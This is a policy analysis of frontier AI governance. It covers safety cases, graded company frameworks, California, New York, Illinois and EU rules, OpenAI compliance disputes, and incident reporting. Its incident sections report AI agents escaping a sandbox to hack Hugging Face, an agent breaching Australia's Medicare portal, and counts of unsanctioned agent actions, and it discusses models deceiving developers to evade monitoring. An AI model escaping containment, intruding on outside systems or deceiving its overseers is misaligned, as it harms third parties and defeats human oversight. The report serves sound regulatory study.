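A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under a threshold policy, the only question is whether tests have found a danger. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new abilities appear at each level of capability and make it hard to keep the argument rigorous.

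In a safety case for Fable, the company might argue that novices cannot get useful help with a weapon because the filter stops most requests, monitoring finds repeated attempts, and the company closes the accounts involved. A reviewer can then attack each step. If one universal jailbreak defeats both the filter and the monitoring, the two count as one protection.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

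| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In staff's daily work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Among customers | Alignment, filters and investigation of accounts |

Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves. But OpenAI judges the evidence itself. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee oversees the process, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

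### Grading the frameworks

Researchers have scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice already in use for each criterion would score 54%.

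The low marks are partly the result of judging a young field by the standards of older ones. The 54% figure is harder to excuse, because every practice behind it is already used by at least one competitor. The researchers also found commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used 37 indicators to collect evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Five companies also answered its survey.

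Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B− and OpenAI a C+. Another panel might have weighed the same evidence differently, and the institute keeps its panelists' individual grades confidential, so small gaps between companies mean little. The index also predates OpenAI's autumn reforms. Still, two assessments using quite different methods ranked Anthropic first and found that even the best frameworks leave too much to the company's discretion.

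The panel's sharpest finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

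### Who could say no

A model's developer knows the most about it and can act fastest, and developers do sometimes refuse to release a model. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. But a refusal costs the company revenue, and the weakened pledges show how competition undermines a promise that only the company enforces. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown.

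A regulator loses no sales by blocking a release. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines for refusing, but the power applies to models already on the market. The United States has no law written for blocking or withdrawing models, and its use of export controls against Fable and Mythos in June was crude. Patro explains that the controls barred Anthropic from serving anyone who was not a US citizen, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A regulator that can block a release needs published grounds for doing so and milder options, such as delaying one feature or limiting access to vetted users.

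A court can demand evidence from both sides and has to give reasons, which would answer the complaint about secret decisions. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. However, evidence from before a release seldom shows that a risk is imminent. Tests might show that a model could help make a weapon, but if nobody yet knows of a person planning to use it, a judge could find that the danger is real but not imminent.

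Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, published by The Next Web in October. The bill did not require outside evaluators to be licensed, so it offered little assurance that they would be competent or independent. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

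A workable law could give the company, a regulator and a court each a role in stopping a release. The company would have to refuse to release a model when its own framework required it, the regulator could impose a short hold on stated grounds, and the court would decide quickly whether the hold could continue. The government would then need less proof to delay a release for two weeks than to ban it permanently.

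### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes five elements for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

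The outline differs from the October bill on state law. Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but considers the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz thinks careful procedures solve most problems with today's systems, but that Amodei asserts without evidence that they will be enough for much stronger ones.

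David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The term describes companies shaping rules to their own advantage, usually by making them too costly for smaller rivals. Anthropic could afford embedded evaluators and repeated audits more easily than a start-up could. Lawmakers can reduce that advantage by applying the duties only to the largest developers, as California does with its revenue threshold.

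The charge fits some of Anthropic's proposals better than others. A waiting period before a stronger model can be used to help build its successor would slow the leading companies first, including Anthropic. The October bill's high standard of proof and its limits on state law would have protected every large developer from having a release blocked.

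## Transparency duties and checking what developers publish

The three American states with frontier AI laws require each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety policy, and they can fine a company that breaks its policy or misdescribes what it did. They do not approve models before release. The European Union asks for similar information, but most of it goes to the regulator rather than the public.

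### What California requires

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, listed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law. A developer must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it widely inside the company. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

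The framework has to cover only "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A company can therefore comply without mentioning biased hiring tools or chatbots that harm a child.

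The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A small frontier developer's report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in its system card, the long technical report that companies already publish with a model.

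Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They do this every three months by default, but can choose another "reasonable schedule". The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require the developer to show that version to anyone, but the evidence will still exist if the state sues.

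SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Small developers must also publish transparency reports, but they face no fine under the law if they don't.

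### New York and Illinois

New York rewrote its RAISE Act before the law took effect. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026 and the governor signed it in March. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces most of the original with California's wording and moves the effective date to 1 January 2027.

The remaining differences give New York's regulator somewhat more control. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer New York's law and can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. Large developers must also share the office's costs and file a statement of their owners and contacts.

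Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission a yearly independent audit start a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). No other state requires such an audit.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
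| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Full version to the regulator, under the Code of Practice |
| Report at release | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries | Full version to the regulator, under the Code of Practice |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No, though the Code usually calls for outside evaluators |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through a separate EU directive |
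| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The European version

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give this to the Commission's AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

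The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. Signatories write a safety framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a report on its dangers and safeguards. They give the AI Office both documents nearly in full, and publish shortened versions only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

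EU officials can therefore read much that Californian officials cannot, though journalists may be able to read more in California than in Europe.

### Rules that a company writes for itself

According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, and its explanation then becomes enforceable.

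A developer that breaks its own published framework could owe California up to $1 million, so its lawyers would prefer the framework's promises to be vague. Suppose a company promises that outside testers will spend 500 hours attacking a model's safeguards before release, then releases the model after 400. It has broken its framework and could face the penalty. Another company that promised only "appropriate testing" and released its model after ten hours of it has probably done nothing unlawful.

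SB 53 also lets companies weaken their promises. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification, but the law would not have stopped the four leading developers that weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

The case for mandating transparency is that nobody knows what a good detailed rule would look like. In its October 2026 comparison of the three states, the American Enterprise Institute defends it as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Capability tests go out of date quickly, so a statute that named a test in 2025 might already be requiring one that every leading model passes.

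A written promise is also much easier for the Attorney General to enforce than a general duty of care. The state would only have to show that the company did not do what it promised, without proving that a model is dangerous or that anyone suffered harm.

The state gives up judging whether the developer's promise was good enough. SB 53's opening findings mention that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no later section requires it. A company therefore complies with the law if it follows a weak framework exactly and describes it honestly.

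The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine for one violation equals roughly 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing, as estimated by Epoch AI. Under the AI Act, a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In California, the embarrassment of a public lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

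OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this release as the first the company treated as High in cybersecurity, a level that requires safeguards under its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI did apply safeguards against misuse. According to its *Cyber Safety* page, it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. But the framework also called for safeguards in case the model itself deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February.

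OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, which in OpenAI's view requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision). OpenAI accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model.

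A clarification released with the product is weak evidence of what the promise meant beforehand, though OpenAI may well have intended that meaning all along. If the new reading materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified version with a justification within 30 days, and a sentence in a system card may not meet that requirement.

The reply also depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This does not prove OpenAI wrong, because a model that can work on code for hours while a person steers it may still be unable to pursue a goal alone. But it gives a regulator good reason to ask how OpenAI tested for the difference.

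Only the Attorney General can take such a claim to court under SB 53. The law sets no deadline for responding to a complaint and does not require the state to explain a decision not to sue. Outsiders may therefore never learn whether officials agreed with OpenAI's reading, thought the breach too minor to pursue, or did not look into it.

### The missing assessments for Astra

The second dispute concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 as the policy that SB 53 requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI is to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the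 tier determines the protections.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. For GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project pointed out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, a danger OpenAI had been warning about. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told *Fortune* that companies may choose their own rules but have to follow them once they are set.

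OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

That answer is partly convincing for hacking and weapons, because a reader can roughly translate a result under one policy into the terms of the other. It does not explain why loss of control is missing. If OpenAI assessed that risk and left the result out, it may have failed to publish a summary that SB 53 requires at release. If it made no assessment, it may have failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI could still answer that the relevant tests appear in the system cards under other names. It would be harder for OpenAI to claim that the result was confidential without some description of what it had removed.

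The four risks are also the ones that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, must assess. OpenAI seems to have written one policy for the EU and California, so a commitment meant partly for the European Commission became enforceable in California. OpenAI may also have sent the Commission an assessment of Astra that Californians cannot read.

SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. The maximum fine is $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately, which would make 12 violations.

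The Midas Project, a watchdog, accuses OpenAI of at least three breaches in 2026. No court had confirmed any of them when Nolan and Forlini wrote in mid-September. The Astra claim looks easier to check than the earlier one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can search the system cards for a tier, while the GPT-5.3-Codex claim depends on how to read an unclear sentence.

### Four ways to check

Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Both OpenAI disputes followed this pattern, with a nonprofit making the accusation and a magazine publicising it.

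Singer, Ziosi and colleagues view SB 53 more favourably in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report. They describe it as a "trust but verify" law, which trusts companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to check the companies' claims. This description overstates those bodies' powers, because SB 53 lets them receive documents, review incident reports and sue, but gives them no right to inspect a company or order an audit.

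The Carnegie report concludes that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models, and it treats how detailed a framework must be as an open choice. That choice will be awkward to enforce because SB 53 expressly authorizes the Office of Emergency Services to make regulations only about which federal standards it will accept in place of the state's incident rules. California may need to win a lawsuit or pass another statute to require more detailed frameworks, whereas New York's office can write a regulation.

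A document request would be the easiest way to resolve the Astra dispute. An official could ask OpenAI for its loss-of-control assessment of Astra, the assessment's date and the name of whoever approved it. The European Commission can make such a request under Article 91 of the AI Act and can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But officials must know what to ask for, and the question about Astra was obvious only because OpenAI had published a specific promise.

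An audit can find problems that nobody already suspects. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. A competent auditor could list each promise in the framework and look for evidence that the company kept it, and would probably notice a missing risk tier early. The auditor must report material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose conflicts of interest.

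The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The audit is also annual. OpenAI released all three of the disputed models between June and September, so an audit might have found the first omission only after the third release. The company has another 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois prohibits payment that depends on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not stop a company from hiring a more agreeable auditor the next year. The auditor may have to read sensitive papers on the company's premises without taking notes. Even on request, the state can see only a redacted version of the audit report. Another section exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests,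 so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

Illinois will also need qualified auditors who are independent of the companies, and few people know the field well. Those who do often change employers, as the Carnegie report's list of contributors shows. Since finishing work on it, one author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the report, but an auditor's staff could easily have similar ties. Illinois's rule on financial interests would not necessarily exclude a former employee of the audited company.

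A whistleblower can reveal what no document mentions, such as an order to skip a test. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or suitable colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report each month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in a report.

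California also makes retaliation cases easier to win. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who sees a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not list reports to journalists among those it protects. The AI Whistleblower Initiative had already said that the protections discussed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on which the law draws, fell short of international best practice. Illinois copies much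 of California's scheme, while New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on other laws.

Outside evaluators are the best people to answer questions about the model itself. They could have tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI's defence depends on, but they could not have decided what the framework's ambiguous wording required. SB 53 requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved but does not require developers to use them, so a company could truthfully report that it used none.

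### Paperwork, attackers and small firms

A company can easily publish a hundred pages and meet every disclosure deadline without changing its conduct. There is no public evidence yet that SB 53 has made any company safer, and the OpenAI disputes are evidence only of possible non-compliance. The disputes do show that publication has some use, because without the two frameworks nobody outside OpenAI could have compared its promises with its releases.

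Brookings describes disclosure as a source of information for later AI policy. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that governments need better evidence, because acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. To provide that evidence, developers' reports have to be comparable. If each developer chooses its own risk categories, tests and tiers, a regulator with five reports may be unable to tell which model is the most dangerous. Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries will make the reports easier to search, but it does not make companies measure the same things.

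Publication could also help attackers, for example by revealing which requests a filter fails to catch. The state laws reduce this danger by requiring summaries and allowing redactions. A company can report how long its testers needed to break a safeguard without describing the method, as Britain's AISI has done. But the company decides what to redact, and could remove an embarrassing result along with a dangerous one. A regulator that receives the full version, as the AI Office does under the Code, can check those decisions, but it must then protect sensitive information that hackers would want.

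The third complaint is that the law is burdensome. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, warned that SB 53's scope and compliance requirements might unintentionally slow AI development. This argument is weak for small firms under the law as California wrote it. Most have no duties under it, and small frontier developers mainly have to publish the short list of basic facts and report serious incidents. The legislature accepted some loss of safety in exchange for these lighter duties. It acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

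The burden is more noticeable for a company just over the revenue threshold, particularly in Illinois, where it has to pay for an audit and a share of the state's administrative costs. If the administrative costs came to $4 million and eight developers split them equally, each would owe $500,000, or 0.1% of revenue for a company at the threshold. The audit would probably cost more, and much of the audit work would be the same for a company a hundred times larger.

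Large developers also face several regulators, though the states have kept their requirements similar. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis of a de facto national standard. All three let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California and New York allow this for incident reporting. Illinois allows it for the whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

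## Reporting incidents and responding to them

A safety framework and a release report describe what a developer planned and found before releasing the model. Incident rules apply when those plans fail. Under the three state laws and the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must tell officials about certain failures within a fixed time, ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, because a company doesn't have to report events that fall outside that definition.

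### The steps in handling an incident

Someone first has to detect an incident and classify its severity. The developer then contains it, notifies the authorities, investigates the cause and publishes what it learned. Finally, the company or the legislature changes its rules. These steps overlap, since a company may have to notify officials before it knows the cause.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers detect incidents in layers. Fast filters check requests and answers, slower and more thorough classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that both missed. Automation is not enough. In a study of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, people reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a developer needs a channel through which customers and victims can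 reach it. Some harms are so widely spread that no company would notice them, and they come to light only through police reports or the press.

Staff classify incidents by separating real events from false alarms and giving each real event a severity level. The industry has no standard scale, so two companies may rate the same event differently. To contain an incident, staff might cut the model's network connection, cancel its passwords or stop the job.

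Staff also need to save evidence that shows investigators what the user asked, what the model did, what permissions it had, and who inside the company approved the safeguards. These logs can contain private conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current systems may not preserve enough to trace what happened when several AI agents work together.

### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

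- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to produce such deception doesn't count.

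Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. New York uses the same four events. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Illinois covers four similar events.

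The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Property damage can therefore qualify in the EU at far below California's billion-dollar threshold.

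| | What the developer reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The four events above | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | The same four events | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Four similar events | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
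| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The Commission's AI Office |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. In that case the developer has to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

New York's deadline is stricter than California's partly because of when it starts. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislators secured the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" test instead. Suppose a developer finds strong signs on 1 March that a model has deceived its monitors, and confirms this on 20 March. In New York, the report would be due by 4 March. In California, it would be due by 4 April if "discovering" an incident means confirming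 it.

The start date of Illinois's reporting duty is less clear. The act takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that start in January 2028.

The EU Code also requires more detailed reports than California and New York do. The two states ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories to the EU Code must also describe the chain of events, the people affected, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York allow but don't require developers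 to amend their first report.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) also refers to a breakout by OpenAI's agents that had gone on for months beforehand. OpenAI disclosed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI seems to have disclosed the hack quickly, but its controls had failed well before then.

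California's SB 53 did not require disclosure of the hack, which the state said fell short of the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident are easy to rule out. The clauses on model weights and loss of control apply only if someone is killed or injured. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the hack is not known to have killed or injured anyone. The third definition requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, which the hack is not known to have caused either. The law counts intangible property, so stolen data could qualify, but only if the loss exceeded $1 billion.

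It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. A model that leaves its sandbox has got round its developer's controls. The clause exempts only tests designed to produce deception, and a general hacking test may not qualify. But the models might have found a hole in the sandbox without deceiving anyone at OpenAI. Officials would also have to decide that the escape demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. New York adopted the same wording, so a similar hack in 2027 would raise the same questions there, under a shorter deadline.

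On 21 August OpenAI became the first major AI company to request changes to SB 53, asking California to strengthen a law it had once opposed. It wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of a serious incident includes conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

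That definition would cover the Hugging Face hack, because it does not require an injury. The word "could" might also bring in some failed attempts. But the definition would leave out a model evading OpenAI's own monitors without touching anyone else's systems, and the theft of a model's weights.

Extending the law to models in training may matter less than lowering the threshold for harm. SB 53's reporting form already has a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so legislators clearly expected some reports about unreleased models. The extension would still make clear that the law covers models early in training, which is in doubt because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

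California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, acted without an incident report. His office opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November Bonta sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports. But the state might have had nothing to investigate if OpenAI had not disclosed the incident voluntarily.

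### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

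The breach had minor effects and injured no one, so it would probably not have been reportable under California's definition unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The European definition fits better, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and a similar breach of a European health portal might have infringed obligations that protect it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 of the AI Act sets deadlines for high-risk AI systems of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. All of these are much shorter than the gap between June and September.

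A deadline that runs from discovery does not help if the developer takes months to notice an incident. It can even favour a company that monitors its agents badly, because that company discovers, and so has to report, fewer incidents. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a monitoring duty. The EU Code partly does this by requiring signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems.

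A foreign government may also hear nothing even when the developer files its report on time, because neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires anyone to warn the country where the incident happened. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could include Australia.

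### Two different counts of 19

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in the ten runs of its hacking challenge that went wrong. Separately, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

The two totals can't be compared. AISI counted single actions by several companies' models in one test, and it knows how many runs had no such action. OpenAI counted whole cases, each of which might contain many actions, and chose which cases to publish. Its total is at best a minimum and doesn't measure how often its agents misbehave.

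A regulator would have to decide what counts as one incident before it could use either figure. AISI's results could count as one incident, because a single test produced them all, or as ten, or as 19. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. The way incidents are counted also affects penalties, because failing to report an incident is a violation in New York, and the maximum fine triples after a large developer's first violation.

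The state laws put the duty to report on the developer, but in AISI's case an outside tester was running the models. An evaluator that sees a critical safety incident can report it through California's public portal. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from everyone else, including a victim such as Hugging Face.

### Stopping a model and stopping a company

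Developers can contain an incident much faster than a government can, but only if someone gives the order. When an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot in September, nearly all the delay came after a person had started checking. OpenAI has a control that stops a job's output within 35 seconds, but such a control would have helped only if that person had the authority to use it before the facts were certain.

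The wider pause that followed, from 20 September to 1 October, was much more disruptive than stopping one job, but it made sense because a mistake in network settings can affect other jobs too. The company chose when to pause and when to restart.

The reporting sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act let state officials receive reports, review them and pass them on, but not order a developer to contain an incident. Some proposals that preceded SB 53 would have required a "kill switch" for certain AI, as the law firm Steptoe notes, but the final law does not. If California's emergency office received an urgent report, it could warn other agencies and telephone the company, but it would need powers from another law to make the company stop its model.

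The European Commission's power to recall models and the American use of export controls are slower or less precise than a developer halting its own model, and neither can recover weights that people have already downloaded. A more practical rule for the first hours of an incident might require developers to have a tested way to halt a model, name someone who can use it at any time, and tell the regulator when they have used it.

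### Three gaps in the definitions

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They applied the criteria to ten documented cases and found that five warranted full escalation, two warranted an alert offering information or support, and three warranted no action. They also compared their criteria with existing rules and found several kinds of incident that those rules are likely to miss.

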